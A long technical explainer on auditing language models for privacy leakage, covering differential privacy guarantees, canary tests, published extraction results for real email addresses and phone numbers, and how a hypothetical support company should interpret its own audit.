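| Each canary seen about once, with the noise adjusted to keep ε at 4 | 0 |
| Loss on the whole text | 0 |

A company that used random secrets would have measured almost no leakage from a model that leaked at least 1.29 under a better test. The zeros mean only that the attack found no leakage, which doesn't prove that those versions of training were perfectly private.

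The audit couldn't have confirmed an ε of 4, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have shown an ε of at most 2.99 at 99% confidence. If training leaked as much as the guarantee allows, about 98 guesses would typically be right, which would show an ε of about 2.4. So part of the gap between 1 and 4 comes from the small number of guesses.

### Why the measured and proven values differ

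A differential privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on how much any record can leak under any attack. A canary experiment gives a lower limit on that maximum, based on one attack against records the tester planted. The true ε lies between the two limits if the proof and code are correct and the audit's estimate isn't too high by chance. A wide gap can mean that the proof overestimates the leakage or that the attack is weak, and it isn't possible to tell which from the two limits alone.

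An early experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows that results from a weak attack can be badly misleading. They trained models with clipping but no noise, so the training had no differential privacy guarantee. Using a standard attack, they still measured an ε of at most 0.11. Anyone who treated this number as an estimate of the true ε would have thought the training was extremely private.

In other cases, better attacks have closed much of the gap. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, audited image classifiers with a guarantee of ε = 10. They chose starting weights that made the planted record easier to detect, which is valid because the proof holds for any starting weights. With 1,000 training images, they measured an ε of 7.21 on handwritten digits and 6.95 on small photographs. With the full datasets, they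 measured 6.48 and 4.96. The proof was therefore not very pessimistic for the smaller sets, and earlier audits with similar access produced low figures mostly because their attacks were weaker.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, deliberately widened the gap between the proven ε and the ε that audits measure. They added a filter that removes unusual examples during training, and proved that the original guarantee still holds. The measured ε fell to about zero in a wide range of audits, with little loss of accuracy. Modi and colleagues acknowledge either that training with the filter may leak less than the proof allows, or that existing audits may miss some leakage.

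For the support company, such a filter would make a canary result hard to interpret. It is likely to remove exactly the canaries that stand out most, while the model continues to train on ordinary emails. A result near zero might then show only that the model never learned from the canaries. (Modi and colleagues also looked at other examples and found none as exposed as a canary without the filter.)

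Canary results alone therefore can't provide the upper limit on ε. If the company trains normally and its audit measures an ε of 0.5, the company can't promise customers that ε is at most 0.5, or any other value.

### Which records and details the guarantee covers

The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, so the meaning of ε depends on what counts as a record. If the company protects each email separately, a customer who sent forty emails gets a much weaker guarantee than one who sent one. Under the general rule, ε becomes kε for k records, and δ also increases. An ε of 1 for each email becomes 40 for all forty, which provides no practical protection.

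The same applies to a secret that appears in several emails. With an ε of 8, the fraudster's chance of guessing a code that appears in one email was at most 1.5%. If the code appears in two, the multiplier is e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and the guarantee no longer limits the fraudster's chance, though the model might still protect the code in practice.

The calculation of ε already accounts for every training pass over the same email, but extra copies of the email in the dataset count as separate records.

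The company can protect all of a customer's emails together by treating them as one record and clipping their combined gradient. This usually requires more noise for the same ε, and it still wouldn't fully protect a phone number that also appears in a relative's emails.

Even a guarantee for the right unit may protect the details of a record less than its ε suggests. Most software calculates ε for adding or removing a record, which limits how well an attacker can tell whether an email was in the training data. Another attacker may already know that it was and want one detail, such as whether the company labelled the complaint as fraud. Switching between two versions of the same email means removing one record and adding another, so the general rule doubles ε. With an original ε of 1, an attacker choosing between two equally likely labels could be right up to 88% of the time, compared with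 73% for membership.

Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Membership* that this difference occurs in practice. They trained thousands of models, half with a chosen record and half with a replacement designed to be easy to tell apart from it. On fine-tuned image classifiers, the measured leakage exceeded the ε that standard software reports but stayed within the limit for replacing a record. Leakage from a simple text classifier also exceeded the standard ε. For a network trained from scratch, leakage exceeded it when they manipulated gradients directly, but not when they replaced ordinary training examples. They didn't test models that generate text.

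The calculation for the six-digit code doesn't need the doubling. It compares training with the email to training without it, and nothing else in the data helps the fraudster guess a random code.

### Private fine-tuning on familiar and unfamiliar text

Two companies with the same ε can differ in measurable leakage. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B on text, some of which resembled its pretraining data. They used four methods, including LoRA and training all the weights. The guarantee protected chunks of 256 tokens.

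One membership attack compared the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from. A stronger attack used a *shadow model*, fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives the average AUC over the four methods, and its last row gives the highest AUC that each ε allows.

| Attack and text | No guarantee | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, familiar text | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
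| Shadow model, unfamiliar text | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Public model, familiar text | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Public model, unfamiliar text | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Highest AUC the guarantee allows | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.525 |

At ε = 8, text that resembled the pretraining data was somewhat easier to detect, even when the model had never seen that exact text before fine-tuning. A company therefore can't assume that its emails are safer because they resemble public text. Canaries that don't resemble the emails may also give the wrong estimate of how much the emails leak.

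The shadow-model results at ε = 0.1 need more caution because they are well above the limit of 0.525. Either the guarantee was false or the attack detected something besides leakage from the fine-tuned model, possibly from the shadow model's own training data. Another reason for doubt is that the AUC was slightly higher at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 8 (0.77 against 0.75) when the researchers trained all the weights on books held out from the model's pretraining data. The attack with the public model stayed within the limit.

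Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for sensitive data. The shadow-model figures only weakly support such a strict value, but the above table of possible attacks gives a good reason not to rely on an ε of 8 to hide membership.

Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected. In most of the tests, the fine-tuned model could still reproduce more than 460 passages from its pretraining data. One method, which trains added inputs and leaves the original weights unchanged, reduced the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

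### Pretraining with a guarantee

Google tried to close that gap with VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters that it pretrained entirely with differential privacy. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Each update used about 518,000 sequences because a large batch makes the noise smaller relative to the summed gradients.

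The researchers tested about a million passages from the training data by giving the model 50 tokens and checking the next 50. They found no exact or close copies, while every Gemma model trained without the guarantee had memorized some passages. This is a good result, but it comes from one kind of prompt. The differential privacy proof also covers other attacks, within the limits of its privacy unit.

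Those limits matter for web data because Google's software could split a long document into several sequences and include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee counts repeated sequences separately. For seven copies, the general rule raises ε from 2 to 14, which is too weak to rule out a nearly perfect membership attack. A phone number on a hundred different pages has even less formal protection, although the noise may still make it harder to extract.

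The protection also made the model considerably less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without the guarantee. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the percentage of correct facts in the output of VaultGemma, which was pretrained with differential privacy. On topics from Wikipedia pages in the pretraining data, VaultGemma scored 22.0%, compared with 26.6% for Gemma 3 1B and 28.7% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with the same training mixture as VaultGemma. Noise that hides one person's phone number can also make it harder for the model to learn a public fact that appears on only a few pages.

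## Measuring leakage of real personal data

The Pile, a public collection of training text, contains an estimated 12.6 million occurrences of email addresses, none of them planted. Several open models were trained on the Pile, so researchers can give one of those models the words that come before a real address and see whether it produces the address.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, did this for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They searched the Pile automatically and then checked samples of the results by hand, because most strings that looked like phone numbers were something else. One was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store. They kept 483 genuine details. For each one, they gave the Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the preceding text and counted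 exact completions under greedy decoding. (The group sizes below follow from the published percentages.)

| Detail | Number checked | Pythia 160M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 214 | 2.3% | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 127 | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Phone numbers without +1 | 61 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 81 | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| All | 483 | 2.7% | 13.6% |

The larger model completed only six of the 142 phone numbers, so its phone rates are rough estimates. The overall rate of 13.6% also depends on the mix of details in the sample, which has three email addresses for every two phone numbers. The Pile has about forty email addresses for every phone number. Weighting the four rates by how common each kind of detail is in the Pile would give an overall rate of about 18%.

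### Real addresses from a blank email header

An attacker who has none of the training text can still extract real email addresses from a model. Makhlouf and colleagues sent 5,000 prompts to GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Pile. Each prompt was an email header with the "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" fields left blank. Over three runs, the outputs contained an average of 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in the Pile.

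The model wrote about 4,963 distinct addresses per run, of which 7.5% were real Enron addresses. Some of the others may be real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile, since the researchers checked only the Enron data. Even so, counting everything that looks like an address would badly exaggerate the leak. With prompts such as "please send an email to", the smaller GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 distinct addresses, of which 27 were in the Enron data.

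Real training text hardly helped the attacker find email addresses, probably because a blank header already resembles the start of an Enron email. Prompts that used the first twelve words of real emails produced 413 addresses. For phone numbers, real text raised the count from 76 to 180. Model size made a much bigger difference. Among Pythia models that differ only in size, the blank header extracted 6 real addresses from the 160-million-parameter model and 263 from the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

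The researchers also pooled their 63 runs on seven models and calculated the share of the Enron addresses that the models output at least once.

| Times in the training data | Addresses | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 26.9% |

The addresses in the last row are 5% of the total but 65% of those recovered. Repetition may not be the only cause, though. In the Hubble experiments, the researchers chose at random which biographies to repeat, but repetition in the Enron emails was not randomized. An address that appears fifty times probably belongs to someone who sent a lot of email, so it appears in many headers, and the attacker's prompts were headers.

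### Why the rates range from under 1% to 20%

Completion rates were much lower in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026). They tested the mGPT models on web pages in 32 languages, all from the models' training data. Each passage contained one person's name, email address and phone number. When prompted with the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model (13 billion parameters) completed 1.08% of about 49,000 email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

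The choice of languages doesn't explain the gap. In English, the model completed 21 of about 2,000 addresses, also roughly 1%. It did best in Swedish, with 67.

Differences between models don't fully explain the variation either, because results for GPT-J vary just as widely. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J on web pages from the Pile in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, while Luo and colleagues tested it on Enron emails.

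| Measurement | Model | Prompt | Email addresses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Up to 80 tokens of original text | 19.6% of a sample from across the Pile |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 200 tokens of original text | 15.5% of a sample from web pages |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B | 100 tokens of original text | 1.08% of a sample in 32 languages |
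| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | Original text | 0.95% of a sample from Enron |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | 5,000 blank headers | 0.43% of all Enron addresses |

The last row has a different denominator from the others. The same 374 addresses can be reported as 7.5% of what the model wrote or as 0.43% of the 86,689 Enron addresses it could have written.

Repetition might account for most of the remaining gap, since the recovery rate in the Enron data rose from 0.2% to 27% with repetition, using the same models and prompts. A business may print its contact address at the foot of every page on its website, so a sample of web pages can contain many heavily repeated addresses. Luo and colleagues also limited the model's output to 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses. No experiment changed just one of these factors, so their relative importance is uncertain. The support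 company can't use any of these percentages as an estimate for its own emails.

### Answers that the prompt gives away

Luo and colleagues argue that most correct completions are guesses. Suppose a web page mentions Maria Lindqvist and then gives her email address, maria.lindqvist@norrbytheatre.com. A model that never trained on the page could still guess the part before the @ sign from her name.

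They measure how much the prompt gives away with a score called the *cue*:

cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

The calculation ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization. For an email address, it scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length. If the prompt contains Maria's full name but nothing like the theatre's name, the first part scores 14/14 and the second about 1/13. The cue is (14 + 1) / 27, or 0.56. If the prompt also contains "Norrby Theatre", the cue is 1.

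For the largest mGPT model, the average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers came after a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Luo and colleagues propose counting a correct answer as evidence of memorization only if its cue is low. When they excluded answers with a cue of 0.5 or more, the completion rate fell to almost zero.

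The paper's best evidence comes from 16,826 records outside the training data. At every cue threshold, mGPT completed these about as often as the records it was trained on. It can't have memorized addresses that weren't in its training data, so most of its correct answers were probably guesses.

That comparison is more convincing than the cue rule, which can both discard memorized data and keep guesses. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rule discards Maria's address even if the model supplied the theatre's domain from memory. It also discards a phone number if the model memorized the last two digits and a nearby fax number revealed the rest, even though those two digits may be all the attacker was missing. The rule can keep a guess when the prompt names a city, because the city hints at the area code without sharing any digits with it. It would be better to keep every answer and compare the success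 rate with the rate on matched controls with equally strong cues.

A few of mGPT's answers pass a strict version of the rule. The largest model completed one English phone number with a cue of 0.20. It is extremely unlikely to have produced the other digits by chance, so it probably memorized the number, though the number may have been widely published.

The conclusion about mGPT may not hold for other models. When Luo and colleagues tested GPT-J on Enron emails, correct and incorrect answers had more similar cues, at 0.77 and 0.55. When Nazare and colleagues reworded their English prompts without changing the meaning, the number of correct email addresses and Twitter handles fell to between a quarter and a third of the original, which also suggests memorization. Rewording a passage usually leaves names in place, so models that relied only on such cues should have done better. This isn't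 a clean test, because a reworded passage may lead less naturally into an email address.

Translating the prompts from English into French reduced the number of correct email addresses from 726 to 121 for GPT-J, but only from 328 to 210 for Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models can retrieve details they memorized in English when the prompt is in another language. Some of the correct answers to the French prompts may instead be guesses based on the names of people and companies, which translators usually leave unchanged.

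Maria may not care whether the model memorized her address or guessed it from a common pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues count a correct address as a leak either way, because it exposes a real person's contact details. This is a sensible way to measure exposure, but a guess often gives an attacker little they couldn't have worked out alone. When Luo and colleagues prompted the models with only a name, around 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and anyone can try firstname.lastname@gmail.com. The difference also matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, because deleting Maria's page from the training data stops the model from memorizing her address from that page, but not from guessing it.

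### Models with undisclosed training data

GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia all date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers still test them because their training data is public, so they can confirm that a particular phone number was in it. In October 2026, Nazare and colleagues reported results for these models and for two from 2024, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The table gives the share of details that each model completed exactly from 200 tokens of the original English text.

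| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Twitter handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 15.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 9.4% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

The developers of Llama and Qwen have not confirmed that they trained on these passages. The lower email rates may therefore mean only that the newer models were trained on fewer of them. Llama's phone number rate of nearly 13% is high, which suggests either that it was trained on many of these pages or that the prompts often contained similar numbers.

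All four models are small by current standards, and the researchers ran them without the filters of a commercial assistant. The rates are therefore a poor guide to what a casual user could extract from such an assistant in late 2026.

### Fine-tuning on hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) worked with 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They fine-tuned models to write each patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the summary. People's names appeared only in the input, which was excluded from the training loss.

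The names hardly leaked. With the preceding 50 tokens as a prompt, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, the original model made 25 correct completions and the fine-tuned model made 91, but each model completed only 15 different names. Over five training runs, the fine-tuned model averaged 46 correct completions of 14 different names. The original model had no access to the hospital's private records, so its 15 names were guesses.

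For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct completions from 83 to 48, possibly because the researchers had replaced names with placeholders in the follow-up plans and the models learned to write placeholders.

Szep and colleagues also compared how often each name appeared in the records with how often the smaller model produced it. Frequency explained less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237). They suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. For example, names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only at a learning rate about ten times higher.

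This result is weaker evidence against the importance of repetition than it appears. The comparison counted a completion as a success if it matched any name in the dataset, even the wrong one for that prompt. By this looser count, the original model produced 3,974 different names and the fine-tuned versions produced an average of 3,640. The analysis therefore mostly measures which names the model tends to write, whether or not it memorized them from the records.

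Repetition may also matter much less for the hospital names than for the Enron addresses, which the models had to predict each time they appeared in training.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can change how an extraction result should be interpreted. Szep and colleagues told the fine-tuned model that it was recovering lost data and again supplied the first letter of each name. It produced 18,232 different names from the records, about four times as many as with the plain prompt. They take this as a sign that plain prompts underestimate memorization. But the original model produced 17,780 names from the same recovery prompts, so nearly all of the increase occurs without training on the records. The support company should also run its extraction tests on the public starting model and report both results.

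One person's risk can also depend on other people's data. In a 2025 paper cited by Subramani and colleagues, Borkar and colleagues found that adding or removing some people's details changed how much a model leaked about others. If some customers ask the support company to delete their emails, retraining the model without those emails could change the risk to the remaining customers. The company would need to test the new model rather than rely on its old results.

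### Random strings that act as canaries

Unlike personal details, some strings in ordinary training data have matched controls. Programmers often publish *hashes*, which are random-looking strings of fixed length that software computes from a file or message. For example, an MD5 hash has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *natural identifiers* for hashes, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and similar strings that were already in the data.

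The original identifier works like a canary, although nobody planted it, because anyone can generate other strings in the same format, and each was just as likely to appear in its place before it existed. Rossi and colleagues generated 127 alternatives for each identifier, put all 128 versions into the same surrounding text, and scored them with membership attacks. Ranking the original among them is an exposure test with a maximum score of 7.

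The alternatives have to match the format exactly. When the researchers deliberately gave the alternatives the wrong capitalization, their test produced overwhelming evidence that a model had trained on identifiers that were not in its training data.

Natural identifiers could also help audit a differential privacy guarantee on a finished model. If the guarantee holds with δ at zero, the chance of picking the original from c candidates is at most

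e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates, this is the limit used in one-run auditing. More candidates make a lucky guess less likely, so each correct guess is stronger evidence. Rossi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Pythia 1B with a privacy guarantee of ε = 10. The measured ε was about 0.1 with two candidates and 1.8 with 32. An auditor would still need to know how many records contain each identifier.

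### The gap between GitHub and StackExchange

The results differ sharply between websites. For Pythia 12B, the simple loss attack had an AUC of 0.718 on identifiers from GitHub but only 0.503 on those from StackExchange. On identifiers that came from the same sites but were not in the training data, the AUC was about 0.51, close to guessing. The GitHub AUC rose with model size, from 0.589 at 2.8 billion parameters to 0.718 at 12 billion, while the StackExchange AUC stayed the same. Even on GitHub, the attack identified only 1.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

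Copying is one plausible cause. Programmers reuse whole files, and projects that depend on the same software package often list the same hash for it. A StackExchange post, by contrast, is more likely to quote a string from one person's computer. Rossi and colleagues removed duplicates when they collected the identifiers, so their results would count a hash that appeared a thousand times in training the same as one that appeared once.

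The mix of formats may also contribute to the gap. About 32% of the GitHub identifiers are 64-character SHA-256 hashes, compared with 12% on StackExchange. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, format affected how easy identifiers were to detect, though longer ones were not always easier. However, the 40-character SHA-1 hash is the most common format on both sites, so the mix probably explains only part of the gap.

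The surrounding text could also make memorization harder to detect. Each score covers up to 256 tokens, most of which may be ordinary text. An original and its alternatives share the same surrounding text, but an AUC for the whole site also compares strings from passages that are easy to predict with strings from passages that are hard to predict. If passages on StackExchange vary more in difficulty, that variation could obscure a small effect of training.

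A second test supports this explanation. It combined several attack scores and ranked each identifier only against its own alternatives. With 100 StackExchange identifiers, it gave strong evidence that Pythia 12B was trained on them (p = 0.0001). The AUC of 0.503 therefore doesn't rule out that the model memorized some StackExchange data.

Other models may give different results again. For OLMo 7B, the same loss attack scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on every part of the training data tested.

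Random strings such as hashes and wallet addresses also differ from most personal details. A hash usually identifies a file or a version of a program, although a wallet address can expose someone's transactions if an attacker knows who owns it. An attacker looking for a person's phone number can start from their name, but most hashes have no name attached. A model can also use common naming patterns to complete an email address, but not a hash.

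The personal data most like a canary is a secret that a computer generated at random, such as one of the support company's account codes. If the company assigned those codes at random, it could rank its customers' real codes against unused ones without planting any canaries. Order numbers usually wouldn't qualify, because companies tend to issue them in sequence.

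## Deciding what a canary result says about real records

Suppose the support company has finished its audit. It added emails from 3,000 invented customers to 400,000 real emails. Each invented email had its own wording and a random six-digit account code in the agent's reply, and appeared in the training data as four identical copies. After fine-tuning, the company sent the model 100 prompts per canary, all containing the invented customer's name and the reply template. No output contained the right code. The company now wants to tell its customers that their codes are safe.

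That conclusion rests on four premises:

- The model trained on the canaries in the same way as on customers' emails.
- The canaries were at least as easy to memorize as the most vulnerable customer's email.
- The test was at least as strong as the attacker.
- The company used enough canaries to detect a small leak.

### Whether the canaries trained like real emails

The company knows that each canary appeared four times, but it doesn't know how many times each customer's code appeared. If every message in a thread quotes all the earlier ones, a code in the opening message of a ten-message thread appears ten times. Deduplication software may keep all ten copies because the text around the code differs each time. A few extra copies can matter a lot, since exposure sometimes jumps from near chance to the maximum when the number of copies doubles.

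These canaries had the code only in the agent's reply, so they can represent customers whose codes the agents looked up, but not customers who quoted their codes in the question.

Real customers also leave traces that an invented customer doesn't. A customer may write again next month, her husband may write about the same account, and the public model's training data may already include web pages with her name. Each of these gives the model another way to associate her name with the code.

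The company could fix much of this by inventing whole customers, with follow-up messages, quoted threads and relatives, instead of single emails. It should add them before its software removes duplicates and personal details, so that the invented records are processed in the same way as real ones. Privacy software may still treat obviously fake details differently from genuine ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a paper on suppressing memorized text, planted records with fictional phone numbers and email addresses on a domain reserved for examples, which is a sensible way to avoid contacting a real person by accident but could cause this problem.

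### Whether they cover the most vulnerable customer

Most customers could be safe while one is badly exposed. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured the gap between average and worst-case risk in image classifiers, not language models. They used 20,000 trained models to estimate the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a membership attack correctly identified 4% of the training images overall, but it identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time.

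An extreme example is a program that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, an attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1 in 50,000, so the program passes any test that averages over all the records. Adding safe records improves the score further, but that person remains completely exposed.

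Training thousands of models to find the most vulnerable person is rarely practical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend planting canaries that imitate the most vulnerable records. In their data, those records were mislabeled images, ambiguous images and unusual images, such as a boat on land. They gave 500 images random wrong labels and trained 64 models. The attack did about as well on these canaries as on the single most vulnerable image. On the 500 most vulnerable real images, it would have scored only 63%, because so few were as vulnerable as the top one.

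One objection to such canaries is that they resemble nobody's data. This objection applies more to text than to the mislabelled images, since real datasets contain labelling mistakes and the researchers checked their canaries against the real images. *MADLAD-400* (2023), which describes a large multilingual dataset from Google, includes 80,400 canaries that "share minimal resemblance to natural data" and suggests using them to study extreme outliers. The support company doesn't know which of its customers are most exposed, so it would have to guess which strange text behaves like their emails.

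The objection that canaries are unlike ordinary emails matters most when the company recovers them. If it plants the most memorizable text it can devise and recovers none of it, that is evidence that the model hasn't memorized ordinary emails either, because they are probably harder to memorize.

Strangeness alone doesn't make text easy to memorize, though, as the experiments with small adapters showed. In the pretraining experiments of *Train Once, Answer All*, several kinds of canary leaked significantly only when they appeared 16 times. A tester who had planted those kinds once or four times could easily have concluded that the model was safe when the canaries were just poor ones.

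### Whether the test matched the attacker

The company's prompts contained a name and the reply template. A former employee might have the rest of the thread, and Wei and colleagues found that attackers with most of the surrounding text did far better than those with only a name. A contractor with a copy of the weights can rank all one million codes, which is much more sensitive than reading 100 replies.

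A tester also has to recognise leaks that aren't exact copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes an experiment on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The researchers prompted the models with 100 words from texts the models had probably memorized, such as software licences and song lyrics, after doubling the spaces or changing everything to lower case or capitals. The models often still continued with the memorized text, although capitals worked least well. The researchers conclude that defences against exact copying are incomplete.

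The support company's audit has the same weakness if it only searches the replies for "482913". A fraudster could ask for the digits as words or in reverse order. The company should try such requests on its canaries and decode the replies before searching them.

### What none out of 3,000 leaves possible

The 0.1% limit given earlier for 3,000 canaries comes from a short calculation. Suppose every canary had the same chance p of recovery. If their results are independent, the chance of recovering none of the 3,000 is

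(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This drops below 5% when p is above about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of canaries.

| Canaries planted, none recovered | Highest rate still plausible | Equivalent in a million records |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Even in the best case, then, a clean result from 3,000 canaries is compatible with 1,000 recoverable records in a million. The result also covers only what this test can recover. If a determined attacker could recover twice as many codes as the company's 100 prompts do, the limit for that attacker would be 2,000 in a million. That adjustment is plausible, since Feng and Stiller's automated search missed about half of its planted secrets after 256 queries each.

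The last column applies to customers only if the canaries were a random sample of customers' records, but the company invented them. It could instead argue that every canary was at least as easy to memorize as every real email, which would make 0.1% an upper limit for each customer, but it has no evidence for that.

Planting more canaries doesn't help with this problem. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which texts the tester drew. In the experiment where a model repeated passages from its prompt, Cooper and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 68.4% to 71.7% for the training passages. The interval is narrow, but the number measures copying, not memorization.

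The calculation also treats the canaries as independent, although they share one training run. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) note in *PrivacyGuard*, which describes Meta's open auditing software, that simple confidence intervals ignore this dependence. Canaries with similar wording are even less independent. Suppose the company had written only 30 emails and used each with 100 different codes. If memorization depended mostly on the wording, the company would in effect have run about 30 tests, and the limit would be nearly 10%. The shared training run matters less if the company makes a claim only about the model it tested than if it retrains every month and relies on the old result.

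If the company assigned its real account codes at random, it can test those instead of canaries by privately running the same prompts for 3,000 randomly chosen customers. If it recovers no codes, the 0.1% limit applies to its customers on average and reflects their real threads, relatives and hidden copies. Testing every customer would ensure that the most exposed one is included, but the attack could still be too weak to recover codes that a stronger one would.

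### When the test does recover a canary

Now suppose the replies contain the right code for 30 of the 3,000 canaries. Guessing would produce at most 0.3 successes on average, so luck can't explain this. The result shows that a model trained this way can memorize such a code under these conditions, and that someone with a name and a template can extract it.

The canary result doesn't prove that any customer's code leaked. The 1% figure, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%, describes canaries written by the same people and repeated four times, so it isn't an estimate for customers. A customer's risk may be much lower if their code appeared once, or much higher if it appeared thirty times.

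Percentages from published canary tests can be far higher and just as hard to apply to real records. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* mixed 100 invented personal records, with up to eight copies each, into a set of 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned a model on the data for six passies. When the researchers varied the wording of their prompts, the unprotected model produced the complete record 77% to 79% of the time. A record with eight copies appeared 48 times in that short training run, conditions very different from those of one email among 400,000. The researchers note that their canary results don't constitute a privacy guarantee.

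The company should still act on the 30 recoveries, because it has shown that the harm is possible and removing the codes from the training emails takes little effort. But it shouldn't notify 1% of its customers or reassure the other 99%.

### Comparing two training methods

Canaries give more dependable answers about which of two training methods leaks less. Suppose customers' codes leak at k times the rate of the canaries. The company doesn't know k, but if k is the same for both methods, then

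customers' rate with method A / customers' rate with method B = canaries' rate with A / canaries' rate with B

A method that halves the leakage of canaries would also halve the leakage of real codes.

Carlini and colleagues used canaries this way in *The Secret Sharer*. They trained many versions of a language model with different settings, each on Wikipedia text containing five copies of a canary made of eight random words. The version that predicted ordinary text best had memorized the canary so thoroughly that an attacker could extract it. Others predicted almost as well and memorized much less, so a developer could choose one of those instead.

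A later example is *Goldfish loss*, a training method that leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never directly learns to predict them. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) planted the same book passages in the training data of ordinary models and models trained with Goldfish loss, which skipped 2% of tokens. The researchers scored each output by how much of the original it reproduced in order, with 1 for a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

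The reasoning fails when k differs between the methods, as it did for one of the five privacy defences that Aerni and colleagues tested. This defence trained its final classifier only on artificial images. It seemed among the most private of the five on ordinary images, but on mislabelled canaries the attack identified 72.2% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the second-worst result. A developer who compared the defences on typical data would have picked one that protects people with unusual records poorly.

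Relationships between records can also change the result. Another defence trained several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trained a final model to imitate, for each image, only the models trained without it. The attack caught 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when the researchers added correctly labelled duplicates. The models trained without the duplicate had often been trained on the canary, so they passed its wrong label to the final model. A test using only canaries without near-copies would have missed most of this leak, which matters for support emails because many of them are near-copies of each other.

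Testing at one repetition count may not be enough to compare methods fairly. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, one setting of the defence strongly suppressed records with three copies but reduced accuracy on mathematics problems from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the defended model still produced 84% of the full records. The support company should therefore compare methods at several repetition counts, with both ordinary and unusual canaries, and check each time that the assistant still does its job.

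### Harms that neither test measures

Some privacy harms don't require the model to output a training text or reveal that it trained on one. *Position*, a paper by Niloofar Mireshghallah and Tianshi Li, lists five kinds of privacy incident involving language models. These include training-data leakage, attribute inference, and the use of a model with web search to gather scattered details. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

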